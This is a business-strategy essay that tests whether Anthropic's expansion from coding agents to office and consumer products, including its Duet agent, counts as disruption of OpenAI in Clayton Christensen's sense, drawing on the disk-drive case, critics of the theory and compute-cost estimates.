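Microsoft is the best-known company to have sold to offices first and homes later. IBM released its Personal Computer in 1981 with Microsoft's operating system, and companies bought it to run spreadsheets and word processors. Families with a computer then were more likely to have a Commodore, an Atari or an Apple. Census Bureau surveys found a computer in about 8% of American homes in 1984, 23% in 1993 and 51% in 2000. By 2000, most of those machines ran Windows.

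People learned Microsoft's software at work and didn't want to learn another system. Anyone who brought a report home needed a program that could open the file. Rival manufacturers copied IBM's design and drove prices down, and they usually sold their machines with Microsoft's operating system installed. IBM's separate home model, the PCjr of 1984, failed within about a year. It cost more than other home computers and couldn't run some office software. On this evidence, Anthropic is right to put Cowork into the ordinary Claude app rather than sell households a weaker agent.

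The comparison fails in several places. An assistant that takes instructions in plain English is easy to learn, so office workers acquire few skills that they couldn't also use with a rival. Files don't tie people to Claude either, because it can write standard spreadsheets that ChatGPT can open. A person can also easily use one assistant at work and another at home. Saved preferences and connected accounts would be a stronger tie, but an employee's preferences and connections are normally stored in the employer's account and stay there.

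Microsoft also owned the operating system, the one program every PC needed, and each extra copy cost it almost nothing. PC makers could install Windows on millions of machines before buyers asked for it. Anthropic pays for computing whenever someone uses Claude, and other companies control the phones and computers Claude runs on.

The most serious difference is that the home market is already taken. Fewer than one American home in ten had a computer when office PCs began to spread, whereas ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Newer technology has also often spread from consumers to businesses. BlackBerry phones were standard in offices until employees began bringing their own iPhones to work, and BlackBerry never became as popular with consumers. ChatGPT reached many companies because their staff already used it.

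### Obstacles

Computing power is the main constraint on a consumer agent. Anthropic admitted in April that its growth had strained its infrastructure and made its service less reliable. Duet opened with a waiting list, although Shao (2026) notes in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* that the company hasn't linked the list to a shortage.

A rough calculation shows why an agent that watches someone's accounts is expensive. Anthropic designed Duet around Opus 5.5, which costs API customers $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Suppose Duet checks the accounts every three hours, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. In a month, its 240 checks would read 4.8 million tokens and write 120,000, worth $21.60 at API prices. At the earlier rate of 15 cents of computing per dollar, this would cost Anthropic $3.24, or about a sixth of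 a $20 subscription, before the user had asked for anything. Checking every five minutes would cost about $117 a month. The token counts are guesses, and rereading stored text is cheaper than reading new text, but frequent checking would quickly use up the fee.

Anthropic passes some of this problem on to its users. Duet checks accounts only every few hours, and Shao reports that these checks count towards the same usage limit as ordinary chat. A user could therefore run out of messages partly because of work the agent did unprompted.

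Programmers put up with usage limits because the tool earns them money, and they often understand what a token is. Consumers may be less patient. Anthropic already faces a lawsuit over how it described the limits of Claude Max, which it advertised as giving "5x or 20x more usage". A US judge dismissed some of the claims in the autumn but allowed key ones to proceed, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether the advertising misled anyone.

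Price is a smaller obstacle than it was in January. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus, which now includes Dots. OpenAI can use advertising to support plans below that price, but Anthropic cannot do the same without breaking its Super Bowl pledge. Battelle suggested in March that a large consumer business might force Anthropic to reconsider.

Anthropic also has no phone or operating system. Apple and Google decide which assistant answers when someone holds down a button, how long an app may run in the background and what it may see in other apps, and Google has its own assistant to promote. Duet partly avoids these limits by working through online accounts that the user connects, such as email and calendars, but it can't replace the assistant that comes with the phone.

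### Should Anthropic want a mass market?

There is a good case that Anthropic shouldn't pursue ordinary consumers. Business users bring in far more revenue per dollar of computing than free users, and Anthropic has been short of computing for most of the year. At 32 cents of computing a month each, the middle estimate for a free ChatGPT user, a billion free chat users would cost about $3.8 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that on quarterly revenue of $17 billion. But at its average revenue per dollar of computing, the same computing would support about $25 billion of sales, if businesses wanted to buy that much. Without advertising, Anthropic would have to make up the lost sales through free users who later subscribed or persuaded their employers to.

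Moreover, Anthropic's advantage is in agents rather than free chat, and a free agent could cost many times more than a free chat. To pursue a billion users, Anthropic would therefore have to give away either a product much like ChatGPT or one it can't afford to give away. The push would also take staff and attention from coding tools while OpenAI is winning over some of Anthropic's largest accounts.

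Anthropic's reasons for staying in the consumer market are partly defensive. Shao points out that a personal assistant could become the first place people turn when they need something done, and that without one Anthropic could lose those daily requests to Meta and OpenAI, even among people who prefer Claude. More small customers would also make Anthropic less dependent on the five buyers who supply a quarter of its revenue. A person who pays $20 for Claude at home is also likely to recommend it at work, which costs Anthropic much less than a sales team.

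These reasons support selling to people who will pay, which doesn't require an audience as large as ChatGPT's. Someone who runs a small business and already uses Claude for invoices may well pay for it to manage family bills too. That person is worth more to Anthropic than a hundred people who ask for recipes, and Anthropic can profit from them without showing ads. Duet's intended audience and the limits on who can use the agents suggest that Anthropic has chosen this narrower market for now. It has not yet said what Duet will cost after the preview.

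## What did Christensen mean by disruption?

Anthropic's path from programmers to office workers, and perhaps on to households, resembles a pattern that Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, described in the 1990s. A small company starts with customers the market leader hardly cares about, improves its product and eventually takes the leader's main customers. Christensen called this disruption. People now use the word for almost any upheaval in business, but he used it more narrowly and didn't think it applied to Uber or Tesla.

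The theory took shape over twenty years. In the Harvard Business Review article *Disruptive Technologies* (1995), Bower and Christensen asked why leading companies so often fall behind when technologies or markets change. Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) gave the detailed evidence. *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), by Christensen and the consultant Michael Raynor, added a second way for disruption to begin. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation* (2015), Christensen, Raynor and McDonald restated the definition because they thought too many people used the term without having read a serious account of it.

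### The disk-drive case

Christensen's main evidence came from the makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's files. He chose them because their industry changed so quickly that he could watch the same events happen several times. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) counted 17 firms that made drives in 1976. By 1995 all of them except IBM had failed or been sold. Another 129 firms entered during those years, and 109 of them also failed.

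Christensen's data on every disk drive model sold between 1975 and 1994 contradicted his first suspicion, that the leaders couldn't keep up with new technology. Established firms led the way whenever a technology gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, even if it was difficult and expensive. IBM and its main rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, a finer component for reading and writing data. Of the roughly sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four used thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

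The leading drive makers fell behind when drives became smaller. In the mid-1970s nearly all drives used 14-inch disks and went into mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments ran. A typical mainframe came with about 130 megabytes of storage in 1974, and that grew by 15% a year to about 350 megabytes by 1981. A typical 8-inch drive held only 60 megabytes in 1981, but it suited minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, and became their standard drive.

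The next size down was the 5.25-inch drive. Christensen compared it with the 8-inch drive using figures from 1981.

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

If a maker of 8-inch drives had asked its minicomputer customers about the 5.25-inch drive, they would have said no, because it held a sixth as much, took five times as long to reach data and cost four times as much per megabyte. But the makers of desktop computers needed a drive that was light, compact and not too expensive in total. Seagate, a start-up, shipped the first 5.25-inch drive in 1980 and became a major supplier for IBM's first personal computer with a hard disk, according to *1980*, an entry in the Computer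 History Museum's history of storage.

By 1986 Seagate was the established firm, a $700 million company that sold 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers. Its engineers developed 80 models of a 3.5-inch drive, but its main customers preferred the larger format because it held more, so Seagate concentrated on 5.25-inch drives. Meanwhile, Conner and Quantum sold 3.5-inch drives for small desktops and portable computers. This account comes from a 1995 retelling of Bower and Christensen's article in *DTACK REVISITED*, a computing newsletter. The smaller drives soon improved. StorageNewsletter credits the engineers who founded Conner's predecessor with the first 3.5-inch drive to hold 40 megabytes, which was then enough for the broad market.

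Seagate's managers had working models of the new technology. If they made a mistake, it was asking the questions that good managers ask. Bower and Christensen, quoted in beSpacific's *Disruptive Technologies*, list them: whether customers want the product, how big the market will be and whether the investment will make money. The answers are discouraging for a product that existing customers don't want, sold in a market that barely exists, so asking these questions carefully leads a company to keep spending on what its existing customers want.

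### Two lines on a graph

Christensen drew the argument as a graph with two lines, one for the performance that an industry's products offer and one for the performance that customers can use. He thought that in most industries products improve faster than customers' needs grow.

Suppose an office needs to store 100 units of files, and its need grows by 10% a year. The leading company sells a $1,000 machine that holds 100 units and improves by 30% a year. An entrant sells a $500 machine that holds only 40 units but improves at the same rate. Its first customers are small shops, which need 40 units.

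| Year | Small shop needs | Office needs | Entrant's machine holds | Leader's machine holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 48 | 121 | 68 | 169 |
| 4 | 59 | 146 | 114 | 286 |
| 6 | 71 | 177 | 193 | 483 |

The entrant's machine becomes good enough for an office when

*40 × 1.3ᵗ = 100 × 1.1ᵗ*

where *t* is the number of years. This happens after about five and a half years. The leader's machine still holds two and a half times as much, but an office would have to pay an extra $500 for space it can't fill. The entrant doesn't have to catch up with the leader, only with what customers need.

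The result depends heavily on how fast needs grow. If the office's need grew by 25% a year, the entrant would take more than 23 years to meet it. If the need grew as fast as the machines improved, the entrant would never meet it.

### The terms

A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that an established firm's customers already value. It can be as small as a fifth blade in a razor or as hard to develop as thin-film heads for disk drives. Incumbents, the firms already in the market, usually win when firms compete on sustaining innovations, because they have the customers, the money and a strong incentive to compete. In Christensen's study of disk drives, only 6% of entrants that relied on a sustaining innovation succeeded.

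Overshooting means improving a product beyond what many customers can use or will pay for. The leader in the example above overshoots its office customers from the first year. Its motive is sensible, because the most demanding customers usually bring the highest margins.

In low-end disruption, an entrant takes advantage of overshooting by offering a cheaper, simpler product to customers who are getting more than they need. Discount stores did this to department stores. Small steel mills such as Nucor's started with reinforcing bars for concrete, which earned the large steelmakers much less than sheet steel did.

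New-market disruption starts with people who don't yet have a usable version of a product. Xerox sold large, expensive copiers to corporations, while school librarians and other small customers made do with carbon paper until rivals introduced personal copiers in the late 1970s. Christensen originally expected disruption to begin only at the bottom of an existing market, and he and Raynor added the new-market kind to explain cases that did not fit. The 5.25-inch drive also counts as new-market disruption under the later definition, because it brought hard disks to desktop computers.

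Both kinds of disruption depend on asymmetric motivation: the entrant wants a market that the incumbent has good business reasons to neglect. A company that earns a 40% margin on its best customers has little to gain from competing for customers who would bring in 15%, while a start-up with no customers is glad to have them. Christensen and Raynor wrote that incumbents ignore an attack in a new market and flee from one at the low end, where giving up their least profitable customers raises their average margin.

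The same desire for profit then leads the entrant to move upmarket. While the incumbent still serves the cheap end of the market, entrants can make good profits by undercutting its higher prices. Once it withdraws, they can only undercut each other, which reduces their margins. To restore those margins, they have to improve the product and go after better customers. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, a history of the theory, credit the strategy scholar Ron Adner and his colleagues with working out this part in mathematical models.

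The speed of disruption depends on how fast the underlying technology improves. Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steelmaker. Compaq, which made personal computers, took only 12 years to match the revenue of the minicomputer leader, Digital Equipment.

An innovation can also disrupt one company and sustain another. Catalogue retailers could use the internet to sell much as they already did. Shops could not use it to lower the cost of their buildings and staff, so the internet threatened them.

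### Four tests

These definitions amount to four tests of whether an entrant is disrupting an incumbent:

1. The entrant starts at the low end of the market or with people who had no usable product.
2. Its product is at first worse by the measure that mainstream customers use.
3. The product improves until mainstream customers accept it.
4. The incumbent has good business reasons not to fight.

The table applies them to the 5.25-inch drive and to two later products that Christensen, Raynor and McDonald discuss.

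| Test | 5.25-inch drive against 8-inch drives | Uber against taxis | iPhone against laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked starting point | Yes, desktop computers | No, mostly people who already took taxis | Yes, a new market for going online by phone |
| Worse at first | Yes, a sixth of the capacity | No, easier to book and pay for | Yes, with a small screen and few programs |
| Improves until the mainstream accepts it | Yes | Doesn't apply, as the mainstream accepted it early | Yes, largely through apps |
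| Incumbent has reason not to fight | Yes, its customers wanted capacity | No, taxi firms built apps and challenged Uber's legality | Probably, because it looked like a telephone |

Tesla also fails the first test, because it started with people willing to spend $70,000 or more on a car, and established carmakers want those customers. Christensen and colleagues therefore expected the carmakers to fight back or buy Tesla.

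Companies that pass the tests can still fail, as many internet retailers of the late 1990s did, and Uber succeeded without passing them. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald called Uber an outlier and suggested that regulation of fares and licences had left taxi firms unused to innovating. Unlike the others, the third test can be judged only after the product has improved, so any earlier answer is a forecast.

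Christensen's advice to incumbents follows from the fourth test. He said a threatened company should keep improving its main product for its best customers and set up a separate division to pursue the new business, because managers in the main company will always find a more profitable use for the money. He admitted that this approach sometimes fails.

### The critics

In June 2014 Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked the theory in a New Yorker essay, *The Disruption Machine*. Her most substantial criticism, according to Slate (2014), was her re-examination of the four industries in *The Innovator's Dilemma*: disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel. She argued that Christensen had hand-picked his cases and that they did not support him. Seagate, his model example of a disrupted company, was still a leading drive maker decades later. US Steel was still the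 largest American steel company, and Kmart, which he had counted as a successful disruptor, had declined.

Lepore also objected to how Christensen measured success. He counted a disk-drive company as successful if its revenue reached $50 million in 1987 dollars in any year between 1977 and 1989, whatever happened to it afterwards.

Raynor replied to Lepore in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. He argued that any threshold for success is arbitrary and that Lepore had not shown that a different one would change the findings. He also compared the steelmakers US Steel and Nucor. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million, but by 2012 each had about $19 billion, and Nucor had been far more profitable over that period. He wrote that a disruptor need not stay on top forever and that incumbents need not go bankrupt. For Raynor, Christensen's theory explains how an entrant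 can succeed.

The comparison with Nucor answers Lepore's point about steel well. But if, as Raynor's general defence allows, incumbents may survive and disruptors may later decline, the theory is much less useful to a worried incumbent than the subtitle of the 1997 book, *When New Technologies Cause Great Firms to Fail*, suggested. Raynor, as Christensen's co-author, also had a stake in the argument. Ben Thompson, who had criticised the theory himself, took a middle position in Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory*. He thought Lepore was fair about weaknesses in some of the studies but had confused the two kinds of disruption with each other and with the popular use of the word.

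Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They interviewed at least one expert, such as a historian of the industry, on each of 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. They asked about four conditions, which differ from the four tests above.

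| Condition | Cases that met it, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| Incumbents overshot, or were likely to overshoot, customers' needs | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Overshooting was by far the weakest condition. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because drawing cost too much, not because audiences found it too good. When asked whether traditional surgery had overshot patients' needs before keyhole methods arrived, a doctor questioned what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" In computing, customers often found uses for extra power as soon as it appeared. This matters because, in the office machines example, disruption slows or stops when customers' needs keep pace with products.

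King and Baatartogtokh's count is probably too harsh on new-market disruption, which doesn't depend on overshooting. A librarian who couldn't afford a Xerox machine was a potential customer whether or not Xerox had overshot its corporate clients. But Christensen and Raynor had written that products almost always improve beyond what customers can use, and the experts thought this had happened in fewer than a quarter of the two men's examples. Low-end disruption, which needs overshooting, therefore looks much rarer than they implied. The experts were giving opinions about the past, and another panel might have judged some cases differently, but it would have had to disagree very often to reverse the result.

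The experts said that old pension and health-care commitments, new economies of scale and the sheer number of start-ups could also explain the failures. When thousands of start-ups try every possible idea, one of them will probably beat the few incumbents, even if the incumbents are well managed. King and Baatartogtokh concluded that managers should use the theory as a warning against complacency, not as a prediction.

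### Can the theory predict?

Christensen and Bower made one bad prediction in their own field when they warned that companies neglecting 1.8-inch disk drives would lose out, as companies that neglected earlier sizes had. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and they told him he was making the mistake they had warned about. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more, and 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry.

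Some tests by Christensen and his supporters were more favorable to the theory. In 2004 he and other colleagues forecast how new technologies would affect six industries, and in 2018 he and colleagues judged that events had matched the forecast in four. Raynor tested the theory on 48 ventures that the chip maker Intel had launched. Researchers who did not know how the ventures had turned out used the theory to predict survival from the original business plans, and did better than chance. About 10% of the ventures had survived. Business students who picked likely survivors did no better than that rate, but improved after a short lesson on disruption.

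Raynor put the improvement at up to 50%. If he measured it against that starting rate, the students would have risen from about 10% to about 15% and still been wrong most of the time. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues accept that the sample was small. They also call survival a crude measure, because a venture can survive without displacing a market leader.

### The iPhone forecast

Christensen's best-known mistake was about the iPhone. In June 2007, the month it went on sale, he told BusinessWeek that it was a sustaining innovation, a better phone than Nokia's, and that existing phone makers would have strong reasons to beat it. He said history suggested that "the probability of success is going to be limited." He was applying his own findings, since few of the disk-drive firms that had attacked incumbents head-on had succeeded. But Digitopoly's *Why the iPhone confounds disruption theorists*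 (2015) observes that by 2015 Nokia, Motorola, Sony-Ericsson and BlackBerry had all lost their leading positions and were close to irrelevant.

Christensen later decided that he had compared the iPhone with the wrong product. According to the 2015 article, the iPhone was a sustaining innovation among phones, but it disrupted the laptop as the main way to get online, because outside developers kept adding apps that made it more like a computer. This explanation fits the four tests reasonably well, but Christensen reached it after the iPhone had succeeded. Anyone applying the tests in advance has to choose which incumbent to compare the entrant with, and a different choice can reverse the answer.

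Thompson offered another diagnosis in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* (2013). He accepted new-market disruption but thought low-end disruption worked only when the buyers were businesses. A corporate purchasing manager, who often never uses the product, compares specifications and prices and takes the cheapest one that meets the requirements. Consumers use what they buy, and they care about qualities that specifications don't capture, above all how pleasant and easy the product is. Thompson argued that a company can't overshoot on these qualities, since consumers don't abandon a product for being too pleasant to use.

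Thompson's point about consumers explains two of Christensen's other forecasts about Apple better than it explains the one from 2007. In 2006 and 2012, Christensen expected cheaper products, assembled from standard parts, to erode the iPod's and iPhone's position once they were good enough. In 2007, however, his mistake was to assume that established phone makers could respond. In Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption* (2015), Thompson described the iPhone as making older phones obsolete from above. Calls, messages and email became a few apps on a general-purpose computer, and skill at making phones no longer mattered much. King and Baatartogtokh's experts similarly found that in 30 of their 77 cases the incumbent lacked the ability to fight back or wasn't free to do so.

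Thompson also argued that internet companies can start at the expensive end of the market and work down, as Uber did. This argument depends on the same cost condition as his theory of aggregators, so it applies less well to chatbots.

The line between business and consumer markets is less sharp than Thompson made it. Shoppers at discount stores are consumers, and millions of them accepted plainer shops for lower prices. But defenders of the theory have conceded part of his case. Fortune's *Apple and the crisis of disruption* (2014) reports that Horace Dediu, an analyst who built his career on popularising Christensen's ideas, admitted that year that the theory needed adapting for consumer technology.

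## Is Anthropic disrupting OpenAI?

Anthropic took the lead in a market that OpenAI had treated as secondary, and it is now moving from there towards OpenAI's own customers. Described this way, the contest looks like one of Christensen's cases of disruption. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks OpenAI made a key mistake when it put retail users ahead of enterprises. Raphaëlle d'Ornano, the analyst who calls coding a wedge, argues in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE that whoever controls how programmers build with AI will control the software that coordinates a company's agents, and will then expand from programmers to all office workers.

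*OpenAI and Anthropic and Pentagon* (Arnett, 2026) suggests why a capable company might let this happen. Arnett, a researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, uses Christensen's idea of a value network, which consists of the customers, investors, revenue sources, competitors and regulators that limit what a company can pursue. In the 1980s Digital Equipment knew how to make personal computers, but its customers wanted more powerful machines, its sales force specialised in large corporate deals, and its investors expected returns that PCs could not yet bring. Arnett thinks OpenAI's investors, who had put in more than $150 billion, similarly pushed it to make money from its huge consumer audience.

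Arnett was writing about the Pentagon dispute and doesn't call Anthropic a disruptor, but his argument supplies the rest of the case that it is disrupting OpenAI. OpenAI concentrated on its mass audience while coding agents were still a market of about $1 billion a year, a twentieth of OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic won that market, improved its agent, adapted it for office workers as Cowork, and in October 2026 announced Duet, a personal agent that competes with OpenAI's Dots.

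Part of Arnett's account has not held up. In March 2026 he wrote that OpenAI's consumer model was failing and that its paying subscribers were leaving for Claude. He put the paying share of ChatGPT's users at about 1%, but OpenAI's own figures for February imply more than 5%, and the number of paying users has since grown by 70% or more. He also reports that over 1.5 million people left ChatGPT within 48 hours of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, but that was fewer than two in every thousand weekly users.

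### Who were Anthropic's first customers?

Low-end disruption starts with customers who want something cheaper and simpler, but Anthropic's early customers were programmers at technology companies, who are demanding and spend heavily. Anthropic also won them in a market that OpenAI already led, with half of business spending on model APIs going to OpenAI at the end of 2023.

Claude is a premium product even among consumers. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) finds that Claude earns far more app-store revenue per user than its larger rivals, though this measure leaves out enterprise contracts and API use. Krim likens Anthropic to Apple and OpenAI to Facebook. Of Christensen's examples, Tesla is the closest to Anthropic.

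New-market disruption fits better. Most people can't program, and hiring a programmer is expensive. Suppose a small letting agency wants a tool that matches tenants' repair requests with the hours when its plumbers are free. A freelancer might charge several thousand dollars, and the need is too narrow for a ready-made product, so the agency makes do with a spreadsheet. Its owner is much like the librarian who used carbon paper because a Xerox machine cost too much. With a coding agent, the owner can describe the tool and may have a working version the same day. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) predicts that whoever wins "vibe coding", or making software by describing it to an AI, will win how people work on their computers.

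A weakness of this reading is that people who couldn't program could already ask ChatGPT to write code for them. Using it was laborious, because they had to copy the code into files, run it and paste any error messages back. An agent does all of that itself, which is a large improvement, but many of its first users were already ChatGPT customers.

The letting agency and others like it also bring Anthropic little money so far. Engineering departments still do most of the buying, and other office workers spend little on Claude. Anthropic's growth came from people who could program before they used Claude.

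Finally, when the agency makes its own tool, freelancers and software vendors would lose the sale, not OpenAI. On 5 February 2026, after Anthropic released Cowork plugins for legal and financial work, software companies lost about $285 billion in market value, according to SiliconANGLE, which still considered Cowork a niche product. Krim thinks Anthropic wants to replace, or at least shrink, the service and engineering firms that businesses hire. The fall in share prices reflects investors' fears, not lost customers, but the theory fits software companies better than it fits OpenAI. They charge for more features than many customers use, and they see a crude home-made tool as a poor substitute. OpenAI would then be a second entrant, because Codex makes the same kind of tool. Christensen had the same difficulty deciding which product the iPhone was disrupting. It looked disruptive only after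 he compared it with the laptop instead of other phones.

### Was Claude worse, and has it caught up?

A disruptive product is at first worse by the measure that mainstream customers use. Claude was plainer than ChatGPT. The Decoder notes that Anthropic deliberately avoided image, audio and video generation, and OpenAI was first with 14 of the 18 pre-2025 features in Krim's count. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans complained that Cowork asked users to install Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. He put consumer awareness of Claude at close to zero.

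But Claude's answers were not worse, and Evans also says that its models were regularly at the top of the benchmarks. The 5.25-inch disk drive held a sixth as much as its rival because nobody could yet make it hold more, whereas Claude lacked features because Anthropic had chosen not to build them. Claude therefore passes this test only if customers judge an assistant by its range of features.

Claude hasn't won mainstream acceptance yet. Few US internet users use it, and visits to its website stopped growing in the spring. Progress on agents may not change this soon. Evans points out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that people who use an assistant so little hardly notice the differences between models. In Christensen's terms, these users already get more than they need. An entrant could try to win them with something cheaper and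 simpler than ChatGPT, but Claude costs as much and offers less for free.

It is too early to conclude that Anthropic fails this test. Even Christensen's faster cases took more than a decade, and Claude Code is less than two years old. Evans also makes a comparison that supports the claim of disruption, although he doesn't use it that way. Microsoft won the browser market from Netscape, but this mattered little because other companies created the valuable services on top of the web. ChatGPT could likewise win the chat market just as agents make chat less important. But that would count as Anthropic disrupting OpenAI only if OpenAI were slow with agents, and it has Codex and Dots.

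### Did OpenAI have good reason to neglect coding?

In early 2025, a sensible manager at OpenAI could have argued for leaving coding agents to others. The market was tiny. Under a fixed monthly fee, a subscriber who asks a few questions a day is much more profitable than a programmer who runs an agent all day. OpenAI also needed the same scarce computers to serve hundreds of millions of free users, and it was competing with Google and Meta for those users.

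The evidence that OpenAI had not neglected programmers was stronger. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that ChatGPT had become a multibillion-dollar business in large part because programmers used it to write, check and debug code and translate it between programming languages. Unlike Seagate's main customers, who didn't want the smaller drive, many of OpenAI's paying customers were already using its product to write code.

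Coding also became more profitable than the mass market once companies bought agents by the token. By the earlier estimates, a heavy business user of Claude Code brings in about $6.67 for each dollar of computing, while a free ChatGPT user brings in about 47 cents in advertising. The estimate of OpenAI's costs may be wrong, but not by enough to close a fourteenfold gap. OpenAI fell behind with some of the industry's most profitable customers, whereas the incumbents Christensen described gave up their least profitable ones.

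Reports from inside OpenAI describe confusion more than deliberate strategy. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists Sora among the projects OpenAI had pursued meanwhile. Former employees said that computing power moved unpredictably between teams. The Sora team was part of the research division even though it ran a consumer app.

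OpenAI's best customers had not asked for most of this. Disk-drive makers missed the next market because they listened to their existing customers, whereas OpenAI seems to have listened too little to customers who were programmers. OpenAI was also a younger incumbent than Digital Equipment, which had been selling minicomputers since the 1960s when the personal computer arrived. OpenAI had been charging for ChatGPT for only 13 months when Claude 3 Opus began to win over programmers in March 2024, so it had had little time to develop fixed habits.

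OpenAI responded quickly, releasing Codex within months of Claude Code, while the market was still small. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding* that developers approved 74.3% of the code Codex wrote and that it had pulled ahead of Claude Code in some respects. Approval rates are only a rough guide to quality, since they depend on how hard the tasks are. Simo called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and said that Codex had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January. Palazzolo also reports that OpenAI discontinued Sora after Simo's message about side quests.

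An incumbent can respond quickly and still lose, so a fast response doesn't refute the claim by itself. The cost of the response is better evidence. In Christensen's cases, an incumbent that fights for the entrant's market has to accept lower margins, which is why it usually prefers to withdraw. OpenAI gave up a video app that earned little, and it gained business customers who by August were supplying more than half of its revenue. Fighting back was the profitable choice, so OpenAI didn't face the dilemma the theory describes.

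D'Ornano's account of the two companies' products also suggests that they want the same customers. She says that everything significant either company shipped in the six months to February 2026 was software for coordinating agents at work. OpenAI's Frontier manages agents from any developer, a bet that models will become interchangeable, while Anthropic's Cowork is a bet that its own agent will stay better.

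A weaker version of Arnett's argument holds up. The size of OpenAI's consumer business probably delayed its full commitment to coding by about a year, and the delay hurt the company, because Codex still has at most a fifth of business spending on AI coding tools. But in a memo of 3 December, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replaced weekly users with expected revenue as the company's most important measure. He could hardly have done that if OpenAI's investors and audience had trapped it as Digital Equipment's customers trapped Digital Equipment.

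### OpenAI as the entrant

In coding agents, Anthropic is the established leader and OpenAI is the challenger with lower prices, so the theory also needs to be tested with OpenAI as the disruptor.

Low-end disruption depends on overshooting, and some of Anthropic's customers complain that they are paying for more than they need. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's account of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says some organisations have already cut back because of Claude Code's cost. Ramp's customers were also slow to adopt Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive public model in the summer.

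However, Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, and Azhar (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that new models seem to set off its growth. Customers who already had more capability than they could use would have little reason to move to each new model. Price may be part of the reason they move, since some new models do the same work for less. Most likely, buyers still want better models but limit how much they will pay for them, as they do with most products.

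OpenAI doesn't behave much like a low-end entrant either. It went after some of Anthropic's largest accounts, such as Replit and Rippling, not overlooked customers. Christensen's discount stores and small steel mills had lower costs, so they made money at low prices, and established firms couldn't copy them without rebuilding their businesses. OpenAI has no such advantage, because investors fund its discounts, and Anthropic could match them if it chose to.

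The shortage of computing capacity explains Anthropic's refusal to renew Replit's discount better than an incumbent's retreat from less profitable customers does. While demand exceeds Anthropic's capacity, each discounted sale displaces a more profitable one. Once Anthropic has spare capacity, turning down a discounted sale would lose it money.

Anthropic has committed to buying far more computing power, so its reason for not competing on price may not last long. It has already begun to charge less. Forrester had expected Anthropic to prioritize cost over new capability in Claude Code for a while.

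### Anthropic's own dilemma

Anthropic has a better reason to neglect ordinary consumers. It tells investors how much revenue it earns for each dollar of computing, a figure that rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Free users lower that number. Anthropic excludes Pro and Max subscribers from its customer retention figure because, it says, people on a fixed fee can't show the growth in spending that the figure is meant to capture. In its S-1, Anthropic doesn't give its number of daily, monthly or paying users, and it describes research priorities, product plans and sales teams that all centre on business use.

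A manager at Anthropic who wanted to build a cheap product for a billion people would have to argue against all of these measures. Christensen described this position, and the company's managers would be acting sensibly at each step.

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that competitors with stronger consumer businesses could win over the individuals with whom business adoption of Claude usually begins. If those people get used to ChatGPT, or to a Dot that already handles their email and shopping, they may ask for OpenAI's products at work. In a leaked memo that The Decoder reported, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's revenue chief, conceded that Anthropic's focus on coding had given it a head start but argued that this focus could become a liability as AI spreads to every team and industry. She was making a sales argument, but Anthropic's warning to investors is similar.

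| Test | Claude against ChatGPT | OpenAI's cheaper models against Claude Code | ChatGPT's mass audience against Claude at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked starting point | No for programmers, partly for people who can't program | No, large accounts | Yes, free users |
| Worse at first | Fewer features but strong models | No clear difference | Yes, for long professional tasks |
| Improves until the mainstream accepts it | Not yet | Some large accounts have moved | Not yet |
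| Incumbent has reason not to fight | Weak, as coding pays well | Only while computing is short | Yes, as free users bring in no revenue |

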